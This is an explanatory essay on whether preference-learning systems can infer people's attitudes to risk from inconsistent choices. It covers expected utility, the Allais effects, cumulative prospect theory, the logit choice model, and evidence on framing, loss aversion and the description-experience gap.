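# Can preference learning recover human attitudes to risk from inconsistent choices?

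## What would it mean to recover someone's attitude to risk?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices, ratings, demonstrations and statements. A system that makes these inferences is called a preference learner. Roboticists use preference learning to adapt a robot's behaviour to the people around it, and AI developers use it to train chatbots on human judgments of which of two answers is better.

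*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner out. Both value Restaurant A more than twice as much as Restaurant B, but A takes no reservations, and both think they have about a one-half chance of getting a table there. Nate goes to A anyway, while Kate books a table at B. A software assistant that knew these preferences and odds could not tell where to send each of them without also knowing their attitudes to risk, meaning how each of them trades the average result of an option against the spread of its possible results.

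The natural way to learn someone's attitude to risk is to watch them choose. But people's choices under risk shift with wording, mood and the level from which they count gains and losses, and they systematically depart from the standard theory of rational choice. Whether a learner can recover a risk attitude from these choices depends on what a risk attitude is, which theory of choice the learner uses to interpret them, and what "recover" means.

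### Lotteries and certainty equivalents

Economists study risk attitudes with lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have stated probabilities. The expected value of a lottery is its average payout, with each prize weighted by its probability. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that this average captures little. A coin flip that pays 10 on heads and costs 1 on tails has an expected value of 4.5. So does one that pays 1,000,010 on heads and costs 1,000,001 on tails, but hardly anyone would treat the two alike.

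Economists measure the difference by asking for a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person values as much as the lottery. A person is risk averse about a lottery if their certainty equivalent is below its expected value, risk seeking if it is above, and risk neutral if the two are equal.

People are not very good at naming such amounts outright, so experimenters usually infer them from choices. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) showed each of 25 graduate students a lottery and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the lottery and each amount. They then narrowed the gap with a second set of seven amounts, and took the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest one the student refused as the certainty equivalent. For a 50% chance of $100, the median was $36, well under the expected value of $50. For a 5% chance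 of $100, it was $14, nearly three times the expected value of $5. So the typical student was risk averse about the first lottery and risk seeking about the second, even though the prize was the same.

### Expected utility

The oldest account of why people turn down favourable gambles is Daniel Bernoulli's argument, made in 1738, that an extra ducat is worth less to a person the richer they already are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells his example of a ticket with a 50% chance of paying 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of paying nothing. Buying the ticket for 9,000 ducats is a good choice for a rich man but not for a pauper.

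Expected utility turns this thought into a rule. Give each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and value a lottery by the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If u is a straight line in money, the person is risk neutral. If u flattens as money grows, the person is risk averse, and more so the faster it flattens. Within expected utility, this curvature is the only possible source of risk aversion, because the rule has no separate term for a dislike of spread itself.

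In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified averaging utilities in this way by starting from preferences alone. They imposed conditions on how a person ranks lotteries, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents as four. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B, so any outcome, however bad, can be worth risking if its probability is low enough. Independence means that if the person prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves that preference unchanged. The four conditions rely on a further premise, which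 Mongin (2019) states separately in *The Allais paradox*, that the person treats a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries as the same thing as a one-stage lottery with the same overall odds.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Philosophers still argue over whether every rational person must meet the conditions, but the theorem holds either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to the claim that every rational person must meet them.

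The theorem also provides a way to measure utility, which a preference learner depends on. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. If the person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. If we had used 1 and 5 instead of 0 and 1, Bangkok would be at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Utility is therefore unique up to scale and origin, like temperature measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A learner may be able to recover the shape of u, but not how much happier Cardiff makes one person than another, because no choice between lotteries depends on that.

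The spacing between utilities, however, can change which choice is better. Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If their utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for staying dry with the umbrella and 10 for staying dry without it, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are ranked the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. A person's ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough for a learner to choose for them under risk.

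If missing out on a table has utility zero and Kate values A more than twice as much as B, then a 50% chance of A has higher expected utility than the booking at B, and she should have joined Nate. An economist of von Neumann and Morgenstern's school would reply that her choice reveals her utilities, and that A is evidently not worth twice as much as B on the scale that governs her choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge this reading but prefer to say that she values the restaurants just as Nate does and weighs the chance of disappointment more heavily. Both readings fit her booking at B equally well, so a learner given only that booking cannot distinguish between them.

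In practice few researchers estimate a whole curve. The usual shortcut is a one-parameter family, constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r), with the logarithm of x in its place when r = 1

Here r = 0 means risk neutrality, a positive r means risk aversion and a negative r means risk seeking. "Constant relative" means that multiplying every prize by ten also multiplies the certainty equivalent by ten. For r below 1, a chance p of a prize X has a certainty equivalent of X times p^(1/(1 − r)).

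For the medians above, the formula gives r ≈ 0.32 when the certainty equivalent of a coin flip for $100 is $36. With that r, a 5% chance of $100 should be worth about $1.20, but the students' median was $14. Fitting the $14 requires r ≈ −0.52, which implies a taste for risk, so no single r fits both answers. A more flexible curve could fit both, because each certainty equivalent supplies one more point on u as long as the top prize stays at $100. Ruling out every curve requires a different kind of example.

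### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais supplied the example in the early 1950s. His own version had prizes of 100 and 500 million francs, and later writers usually put it in dollars. Imagine 100 numbered tickets, one of which wins the draw:

| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
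| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

When people make two choices, one after the other, many take a certain million in the first and a small chance of five million in the second.

Now look for a utility function that fits. Scale and origin are free, so set u($0) = 0 and u($5 million) = 1, and write u for the utility of one million. Preferring A to B means

u > 0.89u + 0.10, that is, 0.11u > 0.10.

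Preferring D to C means

0.10 > 0.11u.

The two contradict each other because no value of u satisfies both, however sharply the curve bends. More data about the same person would not resolve the contradiction.

The table shows that these choices violate independence. A and B pay the same as each other on the 89 tickets in the first column, and so do C and D. Without that column, the two choices are identical, each between a million for certain and ten chances in eleven of five million. Independence requires the person to ignore what the options share, so anyone who takes A should take C. Mongin stresses that Allais offered this as a case about what a prudent and rational person may prefer, and that economists only later came to treat it mainly as an experimental refutation. On either view, a preference learner built on expected utility has the same immediate problem, because no setting of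 its parameters reproduces this person's choices.

### Cumulative prospect theory

The best-known model that can describe such a person is cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in the same 1992 paper. It differs from expected utility in what people value and in how they weigh it.

People in the model value changes. Outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often, though not always, the person's present position. The value function is

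v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

An exponent α below 1 makes each further dollar matter less the further it lies from the reference point, in either direction. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion, the extra weight that a loss carries over an equal gain. (Tversky and Kahneman let the exponent differ between gains and losses, but the two medians came out equal.)

One pair of questions in their experiment isolates the effect of the reference point. In the first, students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum, and set the larger sum so that the two were equally attractive. The median was $112, so to accept a bad outcome $30 worse, they wanted a good outcome $62 better. The second question added $70 to each of the given amounts, which turned all the losses into gains. This time, to accept a bad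 outcome $30 worse, they wanted a good outcome only $29 better.

The other change concerns probabilities. A weighting function w converts each stated probability into the weight it carries in the decision:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The function for losses has the same form, with δ in place of γ. When the parameter is well below 1, the curve is steep near 0 and near 1 and shallow in between. At the 1992 median value of γ, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 99% chance as 91%.

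Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory of 1979 applied w to each outcome's probability separately, which can rank a plainly worse option above a better one. The cumulative version avoids this by applying w to cumulative probabilities. For a gain, the decision weight is w of the probability of doing at least that well, minus w of the probability of doing strictly better. For a loss, it is w of the probability of doing at least that badly, minus w of the probability of doing strictly worse. The value of the lottery is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its decision weight.

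Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the weights with a roll of a die. An even number pays that many dollars and an odd number costs that many, so the outcomes are −5, −3, −1, 2, 4 and 6, each with probability 1/6. The weight on winning $6 is w(1/6), the weight on $4 is w(1/3) − w(1/6), and the weight on $2 is w(1/2) − w(1/3). They fitted the model to each student separately, and the median estimates were 0.88 for the exponents, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With those estimates, the three winning weights are about 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08, so the top prize gets the most weight although all three are equally likely. Losses are weighted in the same way, and their values are also multiplied by λ. The game's total value is then −1.44, which means a person with exactly these parameters would pay about 60 cents to avoid a game that earns 50 cents on average.

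These four medians have become the standard description of human risk attitudes, and researchers often use them as parameters for simulated people. They come from 25 students at Berkeley and Stanford, who made choices about lotteries with prizes up to about $400 but received $25 regardless. Together, the medians need not describe any one of those students.

The weighting function w can accommodate Allais's pattern. Moving from 99% to 100% changes the weight about ten times as much as moving from 10% to 11%, so the one ticket that separates A from a near-certainty matters far more than the same ticket does in the choice between C and D. If we repeat the calculation with w in place of the raw probabilities, both preferences hold whenever the value of one million is between roughly 0.68 and 0.95 of the value of five million. Under expected utility, no value allowed both. But the model's best-known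 parameter values, which are based on much smaller sums, don't predict the pattern. With their exponent of 0.88, one million has only 0.24 of the value of five million, and the model predicts a choice of B. A power function can produce the paradox at these stakes only if its exponent is below about 0.24.

### How a preference learner works

A learner turns a theory of this kind into estimates about a particular person. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete example for a robot that has to move among pedestrians.

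It begins with a value model. Tung and colleagues describe each outcome by five features, among them the clearance the robot keeps from people, its progress towards its goal and the number of collisions. A list of unknown weights says how much each feature matters, and the weighted sum is the reward of the outcome. Since pedestrians move unpredictably, an action such as "slow down" can end in many ways, and 50 simulated runs per action supply the probabilities. Each action is thus a lottery. In the expected utility version, its value V is the average reward over the runs. In the prospect theory version, V applies a reference point, a value function and decision weights to the same rewards. (Their weighting function has a slightly different formula, though it also inflates small probabilities.)

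The value model on its own would imply that people always pick the better option. They do not: in Tversky and Kahneman's data, students' certainty equivalents for the same lottery in different sessions correlated at only about 0.55. The learner therefore needs a rule for how value turns into choice, and nearly all of them use the logit choice rule, also called the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

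When two options have equal utility, the person chooses each half the time. As the gap in utility grows, they choose the better one more often. The parameter β measures how reliably they do this. A large β means they make few mistakes, and a β near zero means they choose almost at random. They choose the better option 73% of the time when β times the gap is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, β has no meaning until someone fixes that unit.

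The last step is to find the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. For example, suppose someone prefers a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100, and the same coin flip to a sure $20. In the model, utility has the constant relative risk aversion form, scaled so that $100 is worth 1, and β is held at 10. If r = 0, the logit rule gives the first choice a probability of 0.27 and the second 0.95, so the pair has probability 0.26. If r = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.63, and the pair has probability 0.50. The choices are therefore nearly twice as probable under r = 0.5, and a finer search puts the best value near 0.4. Real learners apply the same principle to thousands of choices and many parameters at a time.

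Chatbot developers use the same method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this reward model as a binary logit fitted by maximum likelihood, which economists have long used to study consumer choice.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses observed behaviour instead of paired comparisons to infer the reward that would make a person's actions sensible. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method assumes the person acts close to optimally, which is a poor assumption for people who are still learning the task.

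### Three senses of "recover"

Suppose a learner has fitted its model to a few hundred of Kate's choices. Asking whether it has recovered her attitude to risk could mean three things.

The most modest aim is prediction. The learner succeeds if it correctly predicts what Kate will choose next. Researchers can check this by holding back some of her choices and testing the model on them. The model doesn't have to describe how she actually decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that economists sometimes use expected utility this way, purely to predict choices, without supposing that it describes the mental process behind them. A large neural network with no parameter for risk might predict Kate's choices better than any of the models above.

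A more demanding sense is identification, which means finding the parameters that actually lie behind the choices, such as her r, or her λ and γ. They are identified if unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one possible value for each. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true values and can check the result against them. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests with a simulated agent whose risk preference the algorithm had to find among a list of candidates. Even when the agent picked its better option only 60% of the time, the algorithm roughly identified the preference after about 100 rounds. In another run, the true preference, a blend of measures of how bad the worst losses are, was missing from the list. The probability the algorithm assigned to a similar blend then converged to 1.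 That blend had the same proportions but slightly different cut-offs for what counts as a bad loss, and it was wrong, though close enough to be useful for many purposes. With a human being, the researcher has no known answer to compare against, and it is an open question whether a person has a stable λ.

The last sense concerns what Kate would want done for her. Clatterbuck and colleagues break the task of matching an AI agent to its user into three steps: eliciting choices or judgements, fitting a model of the risk attitude behind them, and using the model to take actions the user will approve of. Approval is a further standard, since even a perfect record of past choices does not determine what the user will approve of. Clatterbuck and colleagues also distinguish an agent that serves as its user's proxy, and so should copy the user's risk attitude, from an off-the-shelf tool whose developers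 set or limit the risks it takes. Someone might want a proxy for choosing restaurants and a tool with strict limits for managing a pension.

The question in which Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to every outcome shows that a learner can succeed in the other two senses and still fail in this last one. A learner that knows how the student counts gains and losses can predict both answers, $62 and $29, and may identify one λ that explains them. But suppose the student hands the decision to a program while $70 is on its way into the account. If the program counts from the balance before the money arrives, every outcome is a gain, and the student wants $29 for accepting a bad outcome $30 worse. If it counts from the balance afterwards, some of those outcomes are losses, and the student wants $62. The final sums are the same either way, and the student's choices support both amounts, but the program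 has to use one of them.

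## How inconsistent are people's choices under risk?

A student who wants $62 when a question mentions losses and $29 when it does not would probably give similar answers next week. Someone who picks one lottery in the morning and the other in the afternoon, with nothing changed in between, is inconsistent in a different way, and more data helps a preference learner with this second kind of inconsistency. If that person picks lottery A on 70% of occasions, their share of A choices over 100 independent repetitions will usually fall within 9 percentage points of 70%, and over 10,000 repetitions within 1 point. More data does not close the gap between $62 and $29, because each is a stable answer to a different question. How well a learner can recover attitudes to risk therefore depends on how much of people's inconsistency is random, and so averages out, and how much is systematic.

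### Different answers to the same question

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles ten choices between two lotteries. They repeated each choice three times, mixed in with other questions, without telling the students about the repeats. One of the harder choices was between a lottery with a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, and a lottery with an even chance of 16 or 94. Each token was worth five cents. On each hard question, between 39% and 51% of the students changed their answer at least once, and 90% changed at least one answer over the whole set. When one lottery was clearly better, no more than 6% changed their answer on any question.

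Choices this inconsistent still contain plenty of information about preferences. If all the students were equally reliable, a switching rate of 45% over three repeats would mean that each of them chose the lottery they preferred about 82% of the time. The logit choice rule can easily represent that much inconsistency, but it is less able to account for which questions produced it. Under the rule, people switch more as the gap in value between the lotteries narrows, but in this experiment the gap in expected utility explained little of the switching. Whether a question was hard, in the sense that each lottery had its own appeal, predicted switching much better.

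Some of the switching was also deliberate. Later in the session, Agranov and Ortoleva asked seven of the questions three times in a row and told the students they were doing so. Moods and attention hardly change within a minute, yet 71% of the students gave different answers to at least one question. At some point in the experiment, 29% paid a token to have the computer flip a coin between the lotteries. Most of the students who varied their answers said afterwards that they had done so on purpose, typically mentioning hedging or diversifying. Under expected utility, there is no reason to do this, because a coin flip between two lotteries is never better than the better of the two. In a follow-up with stakes ten times as high, half the participants still varied their answers to a single repeated question, so the small sums don't explain the switching.

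It is unclear how common a real preference for mixing is. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the possible explanations, and attributes most mixing to ordinary randomness in choice and only a small part to a preference for mixtures. The cause matters for preference learning even though choice frequencies stabilize in both cases. If someone picks A 60% of the time because they waver, A is probably slightly better for them, but if they do it on purpose, they may want the 60:40 mix more than they want A.

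Valuations are noisy too. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues asked 2,102 people online to state the prize that would make one lottery as good as another, and asked for some of these prizes twice. The correlation between the two answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.73, depending on the lottery. The correlation in Tversky and Kahneman's data, 0.55, falls within this range. Lasting differences between people accounted for about half to three fifths of the variation in single answers, and noise for the rest. To detect departures from expected utility, McGranaghan and colleagues used the difference between two answers, which contains the noise of both. Lasting differences between people accounted for only 25% to 31% of the variation in this measure. So a single pair of contradictory answers from Kate would be weak evidence that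 she has a stable preference of the kind Allais described.

### The two Allais effects

Researchers now call the pattern in Allais's table of 100 tickets the common-consequence effect, because the two pairs of options differ only in the prize that both members of a pair share. Allais also proposed a second example, the common-ratio effect, and Kahneman and Tversky made a version of it famous in 1979. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities cut to a quarter. In expected utility, with u($0) = 0, the first choice means that

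u($3,000) > 0.8u($4,000),

and multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25u($3,000) > 0.2u($4,000),

so the person should still prefer the chance of $3,000.

The evidence for both effects is mixed, although textbooks treat them as settled. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) reanalysed 143 experimental designs with 14,909 pairs of choices. The standard effect appeared in 59.4% of the designs, 30.1% had no significant effect in either direction, and 10.5% had the reverse, with people becoming more cautious after the probabilities shrank. In an earlier study of 81 experiments on the common-consequence effect, *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) found the standard effect in 46.9%, no effect in 33.3% and the reverse in 19.8%. They called the effect "a fragile empirical finding".

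Much of this variation depends on how experimenters design their studies. In the common-ratio data, presenting the options as plain probabilities instead of as compound lotteries or frequencies makes the pattern about 21 percentage points more likely. Cutting the common ratio from 0.25, the median in the literature, to the 0.01 of Allais's example adds about 13 points. The pattern also becomes more common when the middle prize is close to the top one, and less common as real payments rise. The common-consequence effect is similarly sensitive to design. Blavatskyy and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Huck and Müller in which only 5% of students with low hypothetical payoffs and 8% of those with low real ones violated expected utility.

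The size of these inconsistencies depends heavily on the probabilities used. About a third of common-ratio experiments use Kahneman and Tversky's 80% and one-quarter, and 42% of common-consequence experiments use Allais's original numbers. McGranaghan and colleagues measured each effect as the share of people choosing the safer option in the first pair minus the share choosing it in the second. In past experiments using these values, the common-ratio effect averaged 30 percentage points and the common-consequence effect 17. At other values, the effects were 19 and −3 points, respectively.

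McGranaghan and colleagues' own experiment covered 20 combinations of probabilities, and one of them shows that the common-ratio effect can occur without the common-consequence effect. On average, people needed a top prize of $38 before a 50% chance of it was as good as a sure $15. When the probabilities were cut to a fifth, they needed only $33 before a 10% chance of it was as good as a 20% chance of $15, so they had become more willing to take risks, as the common-ratio effect predicts. In the common-consequence version of the scaled-down pair, people could either keep the sure $15 or take a lottery with an 80% chance of $15, a 10% chance of the top prize and a 10% chance of nothing. This time $29 was enough. Allais's pattern requires people to be more cautious when one option is certain, but here they were less cautious.

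Over the whole range, the common-ratio effect was strongest when the common ratio was small, and it disappeared at ratios of 0.5 and 0.8. The common-consequence effect was mildly positive when the riskier lottery had a high chance of winning and clearly reversed when that chance was 30% or 50%. A separate set of simple choices showed the same pattern. Cumulative prospect theory, with its usual weighting function and usual values of γ, predicts both standard effects at all of these combinations. A learner that fits this theory to the classic questions would therefore predict the wrong direction of change for much of the range.

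### Can noise imitate the common-ratio effect?

Someone who follows expected utility but chooses with some noise can appear to show a common-ratio effect. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, so they choose the better option less reliably. Suppose a person prefers the sure $3,000 and β times the gap is 1. Under the logit rule, they choose it 73% of the time. In the scaled-down pair, β times the gap is 0.25, and they choose the chance of $3,000 only 56% of the time. The 17-point difference looks like a common-ratio effect, although the person's preference satisfies independence exactly. More choices of the same kind would measure the difference more precisely but not remove it.

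McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations instead of choices. They found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference among 900 participants. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise can distort valuations too. If the noise affects utility, the person has to convert a noisy utility back into dollars, and a curved utility function shifts the average answer. The shift is larger in the scaled-down question, where the same noise has more influence. In this model, comparing average valuations is fair only for risk-neutral people.

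They prefer to count a violation only when the majority choice flips. The person above passes this test because 73% and 56% are both majorities for the same side. By this test, 41% of the 143 earlier designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. For the choices in the 2024 article by McGranaghan and colleagues, which cover a wider range of probabilities, the figure is 10% for each.

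The stricter test can also mislead when the data come from a group, as McGranaghan and colleagues point out. Suppose everyone follows expected utility, but 60% prefer the safer option, with β times the gap at 3, and 40% strongly prefer the riskier one, with β times the gap at −8. Under the logit rule, 57% of choices go to the safer option in the first pair and 46% in the pair with quartered probabilities. The majority choice therefore flips even though no one has an Allais preference.

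Both camps' results are compatible with a real effect near the classic values that weakens or reverses elsewhere. A learner can check how one person's choices fit this pattern if it has their choices at many different probabilities, but not if it has only their answers to a handful of famous questions.

### Framing

Unlike the Allais effects, which involve options with different probabilities, a framing effect requires only a change of wording. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the programme that would save 200. Another group chose between the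 same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

In cumulative prospect theory, the wording changes the reference point. Lives saved are gains from a baseline in which everyone dies, and deaths are losses from a baseline in which everyone lives. Each additional life matters less as the outcome moves away from the baseline, so the theory predicts that people will avoid risk when the outcomes are described as lives saved and take risks when they are described as deaths.

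*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The effect was clear but about half its original size, a swing of roughly 25 percentage points. This kind of inconsistency is hard for a learner to detect. If every question in the data describes outcomes as lives saved, the answers may agree well with each other and the estimated risk attitude may look precise, but the learner would badly mispredict the same people's choices when outcomes are described as deaths. Mixing the two wordings would expose the inconsistency, but the average of the two risk attitudes might not describe how anyone chooses under either wording.

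### How large is loss aversion?

Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students had a median λ of 2.25. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. It puts the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. If we ignore curvature and probability weighting, a person with the mean λ would want to win at least $19.55 on heads before risking $10 on tails.

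Two earlier, smaller meta-analyses found lower values of λ, according to the blog Healthcare Economist (2024). Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31 in 17 studies of lotteries with gains and losses of money. Neumann and Böckenholt found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, in 33 studies of how consumers choose brands.

The narrow interval around 1.955 describes an average over studies, and individual people vary much more. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 people in the United States a coin flip that won $10 or lost $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, yet 60% of them took it, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists asked to predict the results guessed 31% for the students and expected a similar share of the general population to accept.

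A general appetite for gambling does not explain this, because when no loss was possible, only 39% of the representative sample preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. The researchers then estimated λ for each person, using a program that chooses each question based on earlier answers. In their three surveys of the general population, 47% to 57% of people had a λ below 1, meaning they gave gains more weight than losses. In the matching student samples, 16% to 32% had a λ below 1.

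Estimates of λ therefore depend on who takes part, and Chapman and colleagues argue that they also depend on the questions. Suppose the least favorable bet in an experiment offers a win 1.2 times the loss. Someone who accepts every bet shows only that their λ is below about 1.2. The experiment cannot distinguish a λ of 1.1 from one of 0.6, and more questions of the same kind would not help. In an earlier survey of a general population, von Gaudecker and colleagues reported a median λ of 2.38 from 56 lotteries, none of which had a negative expected value. Other studies inflate their estimates by offering a wider range of gains than of losses, or by setting a risky option against the status quo, so that reluctance to change anything looks like loss aversion.

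Brown and colleagues are less inclined to blame study design, because few of the study characteristics they recorded were associated with substantially different estimates. But comparing studies reveals little about a feature that most of them share. If losing bets are rare throughout the literature, their absence could raise the average estimate without causing differences between studies.

The size of the stakes may also matter. Yechiam (2019), in *Acceptable Losses*, reviewed the early experiments and concluded that people gave extra weight to very large losses but often not to small ones. That fits the many Americans who accepted a possible loss of $12, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most of the Pittsburgh students refused the same bet. A λ near 2 is therefore a reasonable first guess for a preference learner to use for a student, but a poor one for someone whose background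 is unknown. A λ measured with $10 bets also may not apply to decisions about a pension.

### Prospect theory's original questions

The case for prospect theory rests on several effects. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article drew on 20 choices. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) groups these into 13 contrasts, each comparing answers to related questions, such as the two common-ratio pairs. The contrasts cover six departures from expected utility, including framing, the overweighting of small probabilities, and the switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses.

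Ruggeri and colleagues put the questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts to suit the place and time. The results held for 94% of the items and for 12 of the 13 contrasts, though some effects were smaller than in 1979. In some countries every contrast replicated.

This result is compatible with the fragile Allais effects because the two findings concern different questions. Ruggeri and colleagues reused the questions that Kahneman and Tversky had picked to show departures from expected utility, and still found those departures almost everywhere. McGranaghan and colleagues used values other than the classic ones and found that the effects changed. A learner can therefore use the 1979 patterns for similar questions, but there is much less reason to assume that they hold at the same strength in every choice a person makes.

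### Probabilities read and probabilities learned

In nearly all these experiments, people read the probabilities, whereas outside the laboratory they more often learn them from experience. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) contrasts reading about a medicine's side effects with trying out software before its release. People's choices differ systematically between the two modes, although both can in principle lead to the same knowledge and the same decision.

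*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) showed that people can choose very differently between the same two options depending on whether they read about them or learn about them from experience. Some participants read a description of the options. Others saw two unlabelled buttons and pressed each as often as they liked, seeing a payoff every time, before making one choice that counted. When the options were a 10% chance of 32 points and a sure 3, 48% of the readers took the gamble, but only 20% of the samplers did. When the options were an 80% chance of 4 points and a sure 3, 36% of the readers gambled, compared with 88% of the samplers. In both problems, the samplers chose as if the rare event, which was winning in the first and not winning in the second, counted for less than it did for the readers.

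The gap can reverse the common-ratio effect. When the probabilities in the second problem were cut to a quarter of their original values, people chose between a 20% chance of 4 points and a 25% chance of 3. With this change, the share taking the riskier option rose from 36% to 64% among readers but fell from 88% to 44% among samplers.

Small samples explain part of this gap. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome whose probability is 10%. If that outcome is the 32 points, turning the gamble down is sensible given what they have seen. A learner that assumes this person knows the true odds will mistake missing information for an attitude to risk. Observing more of the same person's choices won't correct the mistake unless the person also samples more. But Wulff and colleagues found that a gap between the two kinds of choice remained even when sampling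 error was almost absent.

A weighting function estimated from laboratory lotteries, where the odds are described, may not apply to drivers or shoppers, who learn the odds from experience. The typical student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, when told of a 5% chance of winning $100, acted as though the chance were larger. The same student might almost ignore a 5% chance of a traffic jam on a familiar road.

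The table gives the typical size of each pattern and the effect of collecting more data of the same kind. "Points" are percentage points.

| Pattern | Typical size | Would more data of the same kind remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between the same two lotteries | 39% to 51% of students switched within three repeats of a hard question | Yes, if the person is wavering. If they switch on purpose, the data settle on the mix they want |
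| Common-ratio effect | 30 points at the classic probabilities, 19 elsewhere, and none at large common ratios | No, and this includes any part that noise creates |
| Common-consequence effect | 17 points at the classic probabilities, −3 elsewhere | No |
| Framing effect in the disease problem | 50 points originally, about half that in the large replication | No |
| Loss aversion | Average λ of 1.96 across studies, but below 1 for about half of US adults | No, and questions without losing bets cannot reveal a λ below 1 |
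| Description-experience gap | 28 and 52 points in two well-known problems | No. More sampling by the person would remove only the part that comes from small samples |

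## What goes wrong if the learner assumes expected utility plus noise?

Most preference learners assume that people maximise expected utility but make random mistakes, which the learners model with the logit choice rule. Tung and colleagues describe this as the standard assumption in learning from comparisons. Work on inverse reinforcement learning also makes this assumption, and most of it treats people as risk-neutral, according to Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Risk-neutral here means neutral about reward, not money. Reward can flatten as money grows, so a person who is risk-neutral about reward is an expected utility maximiser.

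The assumption is popular partly because it is convenient. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward, so developers can use a reward learned on the same assumption without changing the algorithm.

It also survives because the training data rarely test it. The people who rate a chatbot's answers mostly compare finished ones, which they can read in full, so nothing is left to chance. With no probabilities to weigh, the comparison contains almost no information about risk. (An answer that recommends a gamble, such as a speculative investment, is a partial exception.)

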